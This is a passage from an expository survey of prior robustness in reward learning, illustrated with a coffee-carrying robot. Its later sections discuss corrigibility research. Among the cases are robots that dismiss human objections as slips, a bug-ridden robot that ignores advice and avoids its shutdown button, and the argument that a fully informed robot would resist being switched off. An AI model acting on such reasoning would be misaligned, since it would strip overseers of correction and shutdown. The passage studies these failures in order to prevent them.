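Designers who add a reserve prior still have to choose it, and its breadth alone can determine the answer. In a sensitivity analysis, they instead choose a class of priors and work out the smallest and largest answers that any prior in it would give. Their doubts about the prior hardly matter if this range is narrow, but a wide range means the answer depends on assumptions they can't defend.

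Pericchi (1998), in *Sets of Prior Probabilities and Bayesian Robustness*, distinguishes two ways of choosing a class of priors. In the first, every prior should be a belief someone could reasonably hold. In the second, only the class as a whole has to be reasonable, and individual priors can be quite odd. The difference matters because the ends of the range often come from odd priors.

### The range when the contamination can be anything

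The most cautious choice is the ε-contamination class in which the added distribution q can be any distribution. Sivaganesan (1993), in *Range of the Posterior Probability of an Interval*, credits Peter Huber with working out the range of posterior probabilities for this class in 1973. Berger and Berliner studied the same problem in 1986.

The derivation takes only a few lines. Let A be a set of rewards, such as all those with a person weight other than 0. Let m₀ be the probability the base gave to the answers, and P₀(A) the probability of A after updating the base alone. The base then contributes two amounts to the mixture:

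a = (1 − ε) × m₀ × P₀(A), from rewards in A

b = (1 − ε) × m₀ × (1 − P₀(A)), from all other rewards

The contamination adds some amount s from rewards in A and some amount t from the others, so the posterior probability of A is

P(A) = (a + s) / (a + s + b + t)

This rises with s and falls with t. To make it as large as possible, put all of q on the single reward in A that fits the answers best. To make it as small as possible, put all of q on the best-fitting reward outside A. If L_in and L_out are the likelihoods of those two rewards, then

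largest P(A) = (a + ε L_in) / (a + b + ε L_in)

smallest P(A) = a / (a + b + ε L_out)

In the cup example, suppose ε is 0.05 and the robot asks ten questions in which one path is 1 unit further from the person. The person picks the further path nine times. The base fixes the person weight at 0, so it predicts each answer with probability 0.5, and m₀ is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.00098. The base also rules out every reward in A, so a is 0 and b is 0.95 × 0.00098, or 0.00093. The best-fitting person weight is about 2.2, which gives the further path a probability of 0.9, so L_in is 0.9⁹ × 0.1, or 0.039. Multiplying by ε gives 0.0019. The probability that clearance matters therefore ranges from 0 to 0.0019 / (0.0019 + 0.00093), or 0.68. Before the answers, it ranged from 0 to 0.05.

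### What the designers should conclude

The figure of 0.68 comes from a prior that put the entire 5% on a weight of 2.2 before anyone had asked a question, so it isn't an estimate of how likely the person is to care. But it shows that a 5% doubt about the demonstrations is enough to undermine the base's answer of zero. A doubt of 2.5% is enough for the upper limit to reach one half, so designers who put the chance of misleading demonstrations above about 2.5% shouldn't treat the matter as settled.

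More answers of the same kind won't narrow the range. The table compares the original base with one that assigns 1% probability to a person weight of 2.

| Base prior | Before any answers | After 9 of 10 | After 18 of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person weight is certainly 0 | 0 to 5% | 0 to 68% | 0 to 99% |
| 1% probability of a weight of 2 | 1% to 6% | 27% to 71% | 94% to 99% |

If the base prior gives exactly zero probability to rewards that include the person, the lower limit stays at 0 however many answers come in, because the class always includes a prior whose contamination also leaves out the person. With even 1% probability on those rewards in the base, 20 answers almost settle the question. So if the answers keep favouring the further path, the designers need to change the base, for example by collecting new demonstrations that focus on the person.

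Answers that agree with the base can narrow the range if the designers ask about something specific enough. No data can bring the upper limit for "clearance matters at all" below 5%, because a weight of 0.0001 predicts the same answers as a weight of 0. But the upper limit for a person weight of at least 1 falls to 1.6% if the person picks each path five times out of ten, and below one in a million if they split 50–50 over 100 questions. A weight of at least 1 is also more likely to change what the robot does.

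### Restricting the class

Nobody would have chosen, in advance, a reserve concentrated on a weight of 2.2. Statisticians therefore often limit the shape of the contamination. In 1989 Sivaganesan and Berger worked out posterior ranges for contaminations with a single peak, and for those that are also symmetric. In the cup example, after 9 of 10 answers, these restrictions lower the upper limit quite a lot:

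| Allowed contamination | Largest probability that clearance matters |
|---|---|
| Anything | 68% |
| A single peak at a person weight of 0 | 57% |
| A single peak at 0, and symmetric | 40% |

The symmetric class is smaller but not obviously more sensible, because it assumes that people are as likely to want hot coffee nearby as to dislike it there.

Sivaganesan studied a related class, in which the whole mixture must have a single peak in the same place as the base. In one example, the base is a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2, ε is 0.1, and there is one measurement with a standard deviation of 1. He took the interval that has a 95% probability under the base after the measurement, and calculated how much that probability could change within the class. The formulas above give the corresponding range for arbitrary contamination.

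| Measurement | Range with a single peak | Range with any contamination |
|---|---|---|
| 1, close to what the base expected | 94.5% to 95.1% | 86% to 96% |
| 3, in some conflict with the base | 86.1% to 96.3% | 55% to 97% |

The restriction makes the range about 16 times narrower when the base and the data agree, but only about four times narrower when they conflict.

Another way to restrict the class is to fix the probabilities of a few intervals and leave everything else open. Moreno, Martinez and Cano (1996), in *Local Robustness and Influence for Contamination Classes of Prior Distributions*, show how this can help the designers decide what to find out next. They used the same base and an ε of 0.2, and examined the probability that an unknown quantity was at most 0. They fixed the prior probabilities at 25% below −0.954, 50% in the middle and 25% above 0.954. With a measurement of 0,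 the probability they were examining could still vary by 0.21. Doubt about the middle interval alone accounted for 0.17, and doubt about either outer interval for only 0.03.

They then split the middle interval at 0 and fixed the probability of each half at 25%, which cut the range from 0.21 to 0.087. Splitting the outer intervals would have helped much less. With a measurement of 1, the range would stay at 0.14 no matter how finely they divided those intervals.

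The cup designers could similarly decide that 3 of the 5 percentage points they hold in doubt belong to person weights between 1 and 3. After 9 of 10 answers, the probability that clearance matters would then lie between 34% and 66%. Without that judgement, the lower limit would stay at 0 however many answers they collected.

### Derivatives

Computing a full range can be hard, so statisticians sometimes calculate only how fast the answer starts to move as ε rises from 0. For a particular contamination q, this rate is

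(m_q / m₀) × (P_q(A) − P₀(A))

where m_q is the probability q gave to the answers, and P_q(A) is the probability of A after updating q alone. Berger distinguishes this local kind of sensitivity from the global kind, which covers the whole class. Moreno and colleagues found that derivatives picked out the same influential interval as the full ranges did, and took less work to calculate. They advise comparing derivatives with each other, because a single value is hard to interpret.

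With q concentrated on a weight of 2.2, the derivative in the cup example is about 40 after 9 of 10 answers. Linear extrapolation to an ε of 0.05 would raise the probability by 2, which is impossible. The actual rise is 0.68, because the curve flattens well before ε reaches 0.05.

Although a large derivative is a useful warning, a small one can be falsely reassuring, because it covers only the changes to the prior that the designers thought of trying. Suppose they vary the centre and spread of the prior on the laptop weight, but every prior they compare fixes the person weight at 0. The derivative of the probability that clearance matters is then zero. Geometric mixing gives the same result, since it can't add probability where the base prior has none.

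Even if the designers try the right q, the derivative reflects only the answers so far. Suppose q has the same laptop weights as the base and differs only in the person weight. If the robot has asked only about the laptop, q and the base predict the answers equally well and the derivative is 1. After 18 of 20 answers about the person, the derivative is about 1,600. A robot that picks questions by information gain may never ask about the person. The derivative then stays low, and nobody learns that the prior was wrong.

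### When any answer makes the range wider

Suppose the robot asks the person just one question, a choice between a path further from them and a nearer one. Whichever they pick, a very large weight on distance, positive for the further path or negative for the nearer one, would have predicted it almost perfectly. The range of probabilities for "clearance matters" therefore grows from 0–5% to 0–9.5% after either answer.

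Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994), in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference*, call it dilation when every possible result leaves the range of probabilities wider than before. In their simplest example, someone flips a coin twice. Each flip has a 50% chance of heads, but nobody knows how the flips are related, and they might always match or always differ. The probability of heads on the second flip is exactly 50% before the first flip, but afterwards it could be anything from 0% to 100%, whatever the first result was.

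Constantinos Goutis suggested in a published comment that dilation reveals uncertainty that was already there. In the coin example, nobody knew how the flips were linked, but this didn't affect the second flip's probability until they saw the first. His explanation seems right for the cup as well. The original 0–5% didn't show that the contamination could stand for people with very different wishes.

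Wasserman and Seidenfeld show that contamination classes are prone to dilation, particularly for events that are close to independent under the base. Density-ratio classes do not dilate. They contain every prior whose density, relative to the base, varies by no more than some factor, such as 10. The posterior odds then stay within a factor of 10 of the base's odds, whatever the data. However, density-ratio classes cannot detect exact exclusion, because every prior in them gives zero probability to whatever the base excludes. For the cup prior, the range for "clearance matters" would be 0 to 0.

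They conclude that robust Bayesians shouldn't worry about dilation yet, but shouldn't dismiss it either. Asking a more specific question often avoids dilation. For a person weight of at least 1, picking the nearer path lowers the upper limit from 5% to 2.8%.

### Brittleness

*Brittleness of Bayesian Inference Under Finite Information in a Continuous World* (Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan, 2013) gives a more drastic result. Two people with almost identical models can see the same data and reach opposite conclusions. In one example, they have one measurement, 0.5, and want the average of an unknown distribution on the interval from 0 to 1. The first model is a smooth family of distributions, some concentrated near 0 and others near 1. The second is the same, except that nearly all its distributions have a tiny gap around 0.5, where the density is a billionth of what it is in the first model.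 Only those concentrated very close to 1 have no gap.

Before the measurement, the estimated average is about 0.5 under both models, and under the first it stays there afterwards. Under the second, a result of 0.5 was almost impossible unless the distribution had no gap, so the estimate jumps to nearly 1. Narrowing the gap brings the models closer together, but the estimate still jumps if the measurement is precise enough.

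Their other main result concerns priors that are only partly specified. Suppose someone specifies a prior for any finite number of moments (the average, the average square, the average cube and so on) and allows every full prior that agrees with it. With precise enough measurements, the estimated average can then be anything from 0 to 1, however much data there is. *Brittleness of Bayesian inference and new Selberg formulas* (2013) adds that the problem doesn't seem limited to Bayesian methods.

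One objection is that these priors are contrived, because the gap is exactly where the measurement fell and someone would have to put it there after seeing the data. Owhadi and colleagues answer that the worst prior in a sensitivity analysis always depends on the data. This is true of the cup example, where the weight of 2.2 came from the answers. But this dependence is also a reason to restrict the class to priors that somebody might have held before seeing the data.

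The statistician Christian Hennig made a related objection in the comments on a blog update by Owhadi and Scovel, *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*. Some of their examples rely on a prior with a hole around the truth, and Hennig asked why anyone should worry about such priors, since a Bayesian can avoid them. Owhadi and Scovel agreed that Cromwell's rule, which leaves no holes, gives a form of robustness if the set of hypotheses is bounded and includes the truth, but said the rule isn't enough if the model is misspecified.

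Hennig's advice works when people write down their own priors. When a prior is learned from demonstrations, however, nobody chooses which reward functions it excludes, and the designers may not know that it excludes any.

### Why stability and brittleness are compatible

Sprungk (2020), in *On the Local Lipschitz Stability of Bayesian Inverse Problems*, proves something that sounds like the opposite. Measure the distance between two distributions by total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. Scale the likelihood so that the best-fitting hypothesis has a likelihood of 1, and let Z be its average under the prior. Then

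distance between posteriors ≤ (2 / Z) × distance between priors

In the cup example after 9 of 10 answers, Z is about 0.025 and the factor is about 79. A change of 0.001 in the prior can therefore move any posterior probability by at most 0.08. (With contamination, the largest possible move is 0.04.) For a change of 0.05, the bound is 4, which is useless because probabilities can't differ by more than 1.

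Sprungk explains that his theorems and the brittleness results measure closeness differently. Owhadi and colleagues count two models as close if, for each hypothesis, they assign similar probabilities to the data as a whole, but two such models can still differ enormously at the one data point actually observed. Sprungk fixes the observed data and measures how much the models' likelihoods for those data differ, on average over the prior. By that standard, the model with the gap is far from the one without it. The priors in the other brittleness result can also be far apart in total variation, because they need only agree on a finite list of averages.

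His bound gets weaker as evidence accumulates. After 18 of 20 answers, the factor is about 3,100. This is consistent with the result that enough data make the prior irrelevant, because that result applies only to priors whose support includes the truth. Sprungk points out that an arbitrarily small change to a smooth prior can remove the truth from its support.

For example, one prior might be spread evenly over person weights from −10 to 10, while a second excludes the weights between 1.9 and 2.1 and spreads their probability over the rest. The two priors are only 0.01 apart in total variation. With enough answers, the first posterior concentrates on the true weight of 2 and the second on the edge of the hole, so the total variation distance between them approaches its maximum. Yet a robot with a weight of 1.9 would behave almost exactly like one with a weight of 2. Sprungk also studies the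 Wasserstein distance, which accounts for how far probability has to move, and by that measure the posteriors end up only 0.1 apart. The cup prior is harmful because its hole is wide, covering every person weight except 0.

### Do these results apply to preference answers?

Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan (2013) state in *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference* that Bayesian methods are robust when the number of possible outcomes is finite. A preference query has two possible outcomes. If the model's predicted probability for each answer is wrong by up to 1 percentage point, then over ten answers, nine of them for the further path, the error changes the evidence for a person weight of 2 over a weight of 0 by less than 0.4 nats.

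This assumes that the answers are independent, but the errors may depend on the whole series, perhaps because people get tired or try to be consistent. With a person weight of 0, each of the roughly one million possible series of 20 answers has a probability of about one in a million. If 0.1% of the total probability under that weight were moved onto the observed series, which has 18 answers for the further path, the evidence for a weight of 2 would fall from 7.3 nats to 0.4.

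Demonstrations are closer to the continuous case, since a recorded path can take infinitely many shapes. But a modelling error that falls exactly on the demonstrated path seems unlikely. Inattention and the wrong set of options are much more common errors, and they are enough to exclude the true reward.

### Rewards with many features

The unrestricted class becomes less useful as the number of features grows. Suppose the base spreads the laptop weight evenly from −10 to 10, and the robot asks ten questions about the laptop alone. The person picks the path further from the laptop seven times. These answers contain no information about the person weight, but the upper limit for "clearance from the person matters" rises from 5% to 37%, because q can put all its probability on the best-fitting laptop weight while the base averages over the whole range. With the same questions and answers for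 seven such features, the upper limit would exceed 99.999%.

The remedy is to let q change only the weight in question. Moreno and colleagues describe classes in which q must keep the base's whole distribution for one parameter but has some freedom to vary the other's. If q keeps the base's distribution for the laptop weight, the answers about the laptop no longer affect the range, which stays at 0 to 5%. Fixing the probabilities of a few regions is not enough. Pericchi warns that classes defined this way allow very wild priors and don't make sense in higher dimensions without further limits on their shape.

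Computation is another obstacle. *Robustness analysis of Bayesian networks with local convex sets of distributions* (Cozman, 2013) describes an exact method that runs the inference once for every combination of candidate distributions. With three candidates per weight, eight weights require 6,561 runs and 20 weights require about 3.5 billion. The paper proposes approximations, but designers could also check one suspect feature at a time, which takes eight calculations for eight features. This would miss cases where the person neglected several features and the effects depend on each other.

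For a neural network that can fit any pattern of answers, the unrestricted range is almost useless. As in the earlier coin-toss example, the best-fitting contamination can receive 98% of the probability after ten answers, so the upper limit on the probability of nearly any claim about the reward is 98%, and the same is true of the opposite claim. Owhadi and Scovel suggest using coarser models when information is limited. For rewards, that could mean analysing a few meaningful features, such as distance from people, instead of every parameter of the network, though the designers would still have to know which features to include.

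## How should a system act, and accept correction, when its prior may be wrong?

Even if the designers can't settle what the person wants, the robot still has to take some path. As with the reserve prior, maximising average reward won't make it careful. Under other decision rules, the robot considers a set of rewards or priors and picks the action whose worst case is best.

### Two kinds of worst case

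Suppose the robot knows that the laptop weight is 1, but the person weight could be 0 or 2. Path A stays 5 units from the laptop and 1 from the person. Path B stays 3 units from the laptop and 4 from the person.

| | Path A | Path B |
|---|---|---|
| Reward if the person weight is 0 | 5 | 3 |
| Reward if the person weight is 2 | 7 | 11 |
| Worst-case reward | 5 | 3 |
| Worst-case regret | 4 | 2 |

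A robot that maximises worst-case reward takes path A and carries the coffee past the person. The worst case for both paths is a person weight of 0, so the robot compares them as if the person didn't care. A robot that minimises worst-case regret takes path B, because wrongly choosing A could lose 4 units of reward and wrongly choosing B only 2.

Both rules can also be applied to a set of priors by using expected reward. In the earlier example with 5% contamination, after the person picked the further path 9 times out of 10, the average person weight could be anything from about 0 to 1.92. Path A still has the better worst-case expected reward, at 5 compared with 3 for path B. But path B has the lower worst-case regret, at 2 compared with about 3.8 for path A, so the two rules disagree here too.

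Critics often complain, fairly, that both rules are too cautious because the least likely reward in the set counts as much as the most likely one. The rules can also make the robot cautious about the wrong thing. If the person weight can be anything from −10 to 10, path A is best under both rules. Its worst-case reward is −5, against −37 for path B, and its worst-case regret is 28, against 32. The robot therefore passes close to the person to guard against the possibility that they strongly want hot coffee near them. Designers who use these rules have to exclude rewards that nobody would plausibly have, without excluding the true one.

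### Treating a reward function as evidence

Worst-case planning is more useful when the robot can work out which reward weights its evidence doesn't rule out. In an example from *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017), an engineer called Alice writes a reward function for a robot that has to cross dirt and grass to reach a target. She doesn't think of lava, and her test maps contain none. A robot that optimizes her reward function as written may later drive into lava.

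Inverse reward design treats the written reward function as evidence of what Alice wants. It assumes that designers tend to write reward functions that produce good behaviour in the environment they had in mind. That environment had no lava, so any lava weight would have produced the same behaviour there, and the robot stays unsure about that weight. The robot then samples possible weights from its posterior and takes the path with the best worst-case reward over the sample.

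In simulations where lava covered 5% of the test map, this robot entered lava much less often than one that took the reward function literally. It also avoided lava when it had no lava feature and received only 50 raw measurements of each square. Both robots did worse when Alice's reward function relied on a classifier that could identify only the three safe kinds of terrain, since the classifier could mistake lava for the target.

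Worst-case reward depends on where each feature's zero lies, which is a technical weakness. If the coffee robot's designers recorded distance from the person as the amount above 4 units, path A would score 5 or −1, path B would score 3 either way, and the rule would then choose B. Regret doesn't have this problem, because a shift in the zero cancels out when comparing two paths. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried several reference points and got the best results by setting the average features from the training environment to zero.

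Their robot avoids anything unfamiliar, even a giant pot of gold, so they expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be important. They also warn that the method needs a prior that includes something close to the true reward. If the robot described terrain by its red, green and blue values, for example, probably no weighted sum of those values would express what Alice wants.

The same reasoning would help with demonstrations in which the person always sat beside the laptop, because the robot would leave both weights open. It wouldn't help with inattention, because in that case the layout did give the person a chance to show they cared.

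### Choosing when many rewards fit

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, develop a more general version of the worst-case approach. They call the reward functions that fit the feedback equally well the feasible set, and there are often many of them. They choose whatever has the smallest worst-case loss over this set, whereas most methods pick one reward function from it arbitrarily and act as if it were true. For planning, the loss is regret.

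The size of that smallest worst-case loss shows whether the robot needs more feedback before it acts. Lazzati and Metelli call it the "uninformativeness" of the feedback. If the person weight is either 0 or 2, always taking path B gives a worst-case regret of 2. If the robot instead takes path A with probability 1/3 and path B otherwise, its average regret is 4/3 under either weight, so the uninformativeness is 4/3.

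If the goal is to output a reward function instead of a plan, the best choice may lie outside the feasible set. For example, if the feasible person weights are 0 and 2, a weight of 1 is wrong by at most 1, even though it fits none of the feedback.

These guarantees assume that the feasible set contains the true reward. Suppose the set instead contains only rewards with a positive laptop weight and a person weight of 0. Path A is then best under every reward in the set, so the uninformativeness is zero, but the robot's regret under the true reward is 4. Worst-case planning over the wrong set can therefore make designers more confident in a bad plan.

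### Hypotheses that leave things open

Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy developed and began publishing with Alexander Appel in 2020, is a theory of learning for agents that can't describe the world completely. An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis gives a probability to everything the agent might observe. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, so it can describe some things and leave others open. In Lindley's repeating 011 sequence, one such hypothesis is that every third digit is a zero, with no claim about the rest.

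The agent picks the policy with the best worst-case expected reward over each set. If one of its partial descriptions is true, then under suitable conditions the agent can learn to do about as well as that description guarantees, even if no hypothesis describes the rest of the world. An agent that simply recalculates its worst case after each observation may abandon a plan that was best at the time it was made. Infra-Bayesian updating avoids this by keeping track of the reward at stake in outcomes that didn't happen.

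The theory is mostly about uncertainty over the environment, with the reward function given. A reward learner could use a set of reward functions as a hypothesis, such as all those with a laptop weight of 1 and a person weight between 0 and 2. At least one such set would still have to contain the true reward function. Maximising worst-case reward over the set in this example would again lead the robot to take path A.

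### Why an uncertain robot lets people stop it

A robot can also propose a plan and wait to see whether anyone stops it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies when a robot has reason to do this. The robot can act at once, switch itself off for a reward of 0, or announce its plan and let a person decide whether to stop it. Its objective is to maximise the person's reward, but it is uncertain what that reward is.

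*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) works through an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Rob, an AI assistant, is considering booking an expensive hotel for Alice and thinks the booking could be worth anything from −40 to 60 to her, all equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks, Alice approves 60% of the time, and those bookings are worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18. The extra 8 comes from the 40% of cases where Alice stops a booking that would have been worth −20 to her on average.

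When acting looks better than switching off, the gain from waiting is the probability that the action is bad times the average loss when it is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person always decides correctly, waiting is never worse than acting or switching off, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. But the gain can be small. If Rob thinks the hotel is worth between −10 and 90, booking is worth 40 and waiting is worth 40.5.

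If the robot's prior excludes every reward under which the person would object, the robot assigns zero probability to the action being bad and expects no gain from waiting for the person's decision. Even a tiny chance that the person will stop a good action by mistake then makes waiting worse than acting, by the robot's estimate.

### When an objection looks like a mistake

In the cup example, suppose the robot proposes path A and takes path B if the person stops it. If the person weight is 0, path A is better by 2 units. Under the usual Boltzmann-rational model, the person then stops it by mistake 12% of the time. If the weight is 2, path B is better by 4 units and the person stops the robot 98% of the time. The table shows how the robot values letting the person decide, and how many stops in a row would convince it that path B is better. (This assumes that it treats each stop as separate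 evidence.)

| Prior probability of a person weight of 2 | Gain from deferring to a person who never slips | Gain from deferring to a person who sometimes slips | Stops needed to change the robot's mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4 | 0.18 | 1 |
| 1% | 0.04 | −0.20 | 2 |
| One in a million | 0.000004 | −0.24 | 7 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.24 | Never |

When the prior nearly excludes the true reward function, the robot prefers not to let the person decide, but persistent objections eventually convince it. If the exclusion is exact, the robot attributes every objection to a slip because its prior allows no other explanation. It does so even after ten stops in a row, which would have a probability of less than one in a billion if the person didn't care.

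Neth finds a similar effect in the hotel example. When Rob thinks the hotel is worth between −10 and 90, deferring to Alice is worse than booking outright if her answer has more than about a 1.2% chance of being misleading. At 2%, deferring is worth about 39.7 and booking is worth 40. If Rob can hear the answer without having to follow it, it books the hotel whatever Alice says. Neth points out that the game was supposed to remove the need to specify the right reward function. If answers can be misleading, designers have to specify the right prior instead, which is probably just as hard.

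A system is sometimes right to ignore a person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. They also show that making a robot as uncertain as possible doesn't fix the problem, because in their simulations extra uncertainty made the robot more willing to wait but less useful. The robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence.

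The worst-case rules from earlier can also weaken the incentive to listen. Neth notes that agents which dislike ambiguous probabilities sometimes avoid free information. In the previous section's example of two linked coin flips, suppose a bet costs 0.4 and pays 1 if the second flip is heads. Before the first flip, the bet is worth 0.1 after its price. Seeing the first flip widens the range of probabilities so much that a worst-case rule rejects the bet, so by its own standard the agent does better not to look.

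### A sign error and an off switch

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, examines what happens when the robot's reward model contains a bug. CIRL (cooperative inverse reinforcement learning) is the framework behind the off-switch game. In Carey's example, a safe action is worth 1. A risky action is worth 2 or −50 with equal probability, and only the person knows which. In one robot in ten, a sign error turns the −50 into +54. These robots also don't know which case they are in, but the risky action looks better to them in both, so they ignore the person's advice. As a result, they lose 50 units in 5% of all games. That is an average loss of 2.5 units per game, which is more than the 2 units anyone can win.

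Giving the person a shutdown command doesn't help if the robot decides whether to obey it. The faulty robot expects to gain by carrying on. Carey then tries several repairs:

- Hard-coding the robot to obey the command works in the simple version. The person advises the safe action and shuts down any robot that ignores the advice. Working robots earn 1 and faulty ones 0, for an average of 0.9.
- If the robot can avoid the state in which the command works, the faulty one does so, and the average outcome is negative again.
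- A large reward for shutting down makes every robot shut down, including the ones that work.
- Paying the robot as much for shutting down as it expects to earn by continuing works if avoiding the button costs it something. If avoiding the button brings even a trivial benefit, the faulty robot avoids it.

Carey concludes that shutdown should depend on a small, simple module that engineers can verify and that works even when the prior or the reward function is wrong. The robot also needs a reason not to remove or avoid the module, which is the harder part.

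### When the robot has learned all it can

Even a robot with no bugs may stop deferring as it learns. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, raised this objection to Russell's approach and called it the problem of fully updated deference. An uncertain robot defers because the person's decision gives it information. But it may do better by learning everything it can from people and then acting alone. If it expects to reach that point, it has a reason to resist being switched off now, since shutdown would prevent it from using what it would have learned.

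Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the problem with the example of an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. The AI is unsure which colour that is, so it can learn this from people, but it is certain that it should make paperclips. A cup robot is in much the same position if it asks detailed questions about the laptop but is certain that the person doesn't mind hot coffee.

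One reply to the claim that a robot's deference must always fade dangerously is that learning everything is harmless if the prior includes the true reward and the model of people is correct. The robot would then know what people want, and they would have little reason to stop it. This is a good reply to that claim, but designers want an off switch mainly for cases where they have got the prior or some other part of the model wrong.

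Arbital's *Hard problem of corrigibility* describes a more ambitious goal for corrigibility, or willingness to accept correction. The ideal AI would accept correction even if its whole formula for being uncertain about people's wishes was wrong. A reserve prior falls short of this because it only adds more hypotheses to the same formula.

### Orders the robot can't explain

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) study a robot that receives an order at every step and can choose whether to follow it. They prove that if the person sometimes makes mistakes and the robot's model is right, a robot that infers what the person wants does better than one that always obeys, though it must sometimes disobey to do so.

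The result changes when the robot lacks features. In simulations by Milli and colleagues, such a robot disobeyed more than it should have and could do worse than a blindly obedient one. A robot with extra, irrelevant features erred towards obedience but still did better than a blindly obedient one. The researchers therefore recommend including too many features rather than too few.

A missing feature can make an order impossible to explain. Suppose three paths pass 1, 2 and 3 units from the laptop, and the person orders the middle one because it stays furthest from where they are standing. If the robot has only the laptop feature, no weight on that feature will make it prefer the middle path to both of the others.

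Whether the robot follows an order also depends on how it estimates the weights. If it ignores its prior and uses the weights that make the orders most probable, it follows any first order that some weights in its model could explain. Milli and colleagues show that a robot using the average of its posterior may not follow such an order, because its prior can outweigh the order. A misleading prior learned from demonstrations could easily have this effect.

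They use the first kind of robot to detect missing features. It obeys the first ten orders and checks how many of them its model can explain individually. If too many are unexplained, it keeps obeying. This improved results when features were missing and did no harm when they weren't. But if the person only chooses between two paths with different laptop clearances, some reward weight on laptop clearance will explain each order, so the check won't detect any missing features.

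Carey describes a worse failure, in which the robot's model treats two different actions as one and the robot always performs the worse of the two. The robot predicts the person's orders perfectly, passes the check and keeps doing the wrong thing indefinitely. If the better action was shutting down, the robot never shuts down.

### Building deference in

Designers can instead reward deference directly, so that it doesn't depend on what the robot believes about the person. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) proposes an agent with five separate goals. In order of priority, they are to wait for approval, keep the off switch working, tell the truth, avoid irreversible effects and do the task.

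The agent gets 1 point for waiting and loses 1 for acting without approval or switching itself off, and a large weight multiplies these points. If task rewards run from −10 to 10, acting without approval can gain at most 20 units on the task. With a weight of 100 on deference, it loses 200 units compared with waiting. Nayebi sets conditions on the other weights so that they can't outweigh deference either. A cup robot built this way would wait for approval of path A even if its prior put all its probability on a person weight of 0.

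Nayebi proves that, for a single decision, the best policy always waits, tells the truth and keeps the switch working. If the agent learns the five goals imperfectly, the bound on its chance of failure grows in proportion to the errors.

The result for longer tasks is much weaker. In the 2025 version, its conditions can all hold only if the agent values reward one step later at less than a ninth as much as reward now. Let γ be that relative value and α₄ the weight on avoiding irreversible effects. The safety margin for avoiding irreversible effects is less than α₄, but the proof requires it to exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times a total of more than 4α₄, so γ must be below 1/9. The theorem therefore covers only agents that barely look ahead, and agents that plan further ahead have more reason to avoid shutdown.

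An agent can also accept correction and still do harm on average, as Nayebi proves. To rule this out, Nayebi assumes that people always switch the agent off when they should expect its action to be worse than shutdown, and that shutdown itself does no harm on average. The first assumption is doubtful for someone who neglected their own distance from the cup while demonstrating. They may notice hot coffee coming towards them, but they could miss a less obvious danger both while demonstrating and when deciding whether to switch the agent off.

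Designers would also have to hard-wire the five goals and measure each one accurately. If someone tampers with the agent afterwards, no general procedure can determine whether it will ever misbehave, though Nayebi shows that checks over a limited number of steps are feasible.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) converts an existing goal into one under which the agent accepts shutdown. Unlike the off-switch game, it doesn't rely on the agent's uncertainty about what people want. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) questions whether an agent should always avoid causing its own shutdown, since encouraging shutdown might be good when the agent's actions would lead to catastrophe. It also seems sensible for the cup robot to be able to invite the person to stop it if none of its rewards explains their behaviour.

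### When the robot knows things the person doesn't

The original off-switch game assumes the person knows everything relevant. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2025) drops this assumption. In one example, an assistant writes code to delete files. The code suits either an old or a new operating system. Only the assistant knows which, and only the user knows which one the computer runs. All four combinations are equally likely.

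| Computer | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | +3 | −5 |
| New system | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user's best policy is to approve only on the new system, which gives an average reward of 1. If the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average rises to 1.75. The best policy therefore has the assistant sometimes act without asking, even though the user is perfectly rational and wants the same thing as the assistant. Garber and colleagues also show that giving the user more information can make the assistant defer less often.

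Deference also depends on other assumptions. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* shows that it can fail if the game has more than one round, if people make mistakes, or if giving feedback uses resources. In *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond ask whether agents still defer when several of them interact. An agent that would defer on its own may not do so in a group, because waiting for approval may put it at a disadvantage if it expects the others to act without it.

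The effort of giving feedback also limits how much built-in deference helps the cup robot. If the robot defers but its prior still fixes the person weight at 0, it will propose path A again the next day, and the person will have to stop it again. Designers could make each stop binding and have the robot count the stops that its rewards fail to predict. Two or three in a row would be a good reason to flatten the prior on the person weight, or to ask the person what they object to.

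## Do neural reward models and language models face the same problem?

When a learner has only a few weights, its designers can write down the whole prior and see what it rules out. A neural network usually stores a single reward function, and its "prior" is whatever it learned from the demonstrations. The network might be able to represent the true reward but never learn it. Language models also differ because their prior is mainly over what they write rather than what people want.

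### Neural reward models

In 2018, Borja Ibarz and colleagues trained Atari agents using both demonstrations and preferences. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (Brown, Ek and Mullins, 2025) lists that work alongside DemPref as an example of the standard two-stage approach.

With neural networks, the second stage can fail because the switch from the first stage disrupts learning, a problem unrelated to Bayes' rule. In *Residual Reward Models*, Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025) trained a reward network on 50 demonstrations of a simulated robot arm pressing a button, then fine-tuned it on preferences. The robot's success rate stalled at 20%. The two stages minimise different measures of error, and when training switched from one to the other, the gradient (the signal for how to change the network) fell almost to zero, so the network could learn hardly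 anything from the preferences.

Cao and colleagues instead keep the first reward fixed and use the preferences to learn a correction:

reward = given reward + correction

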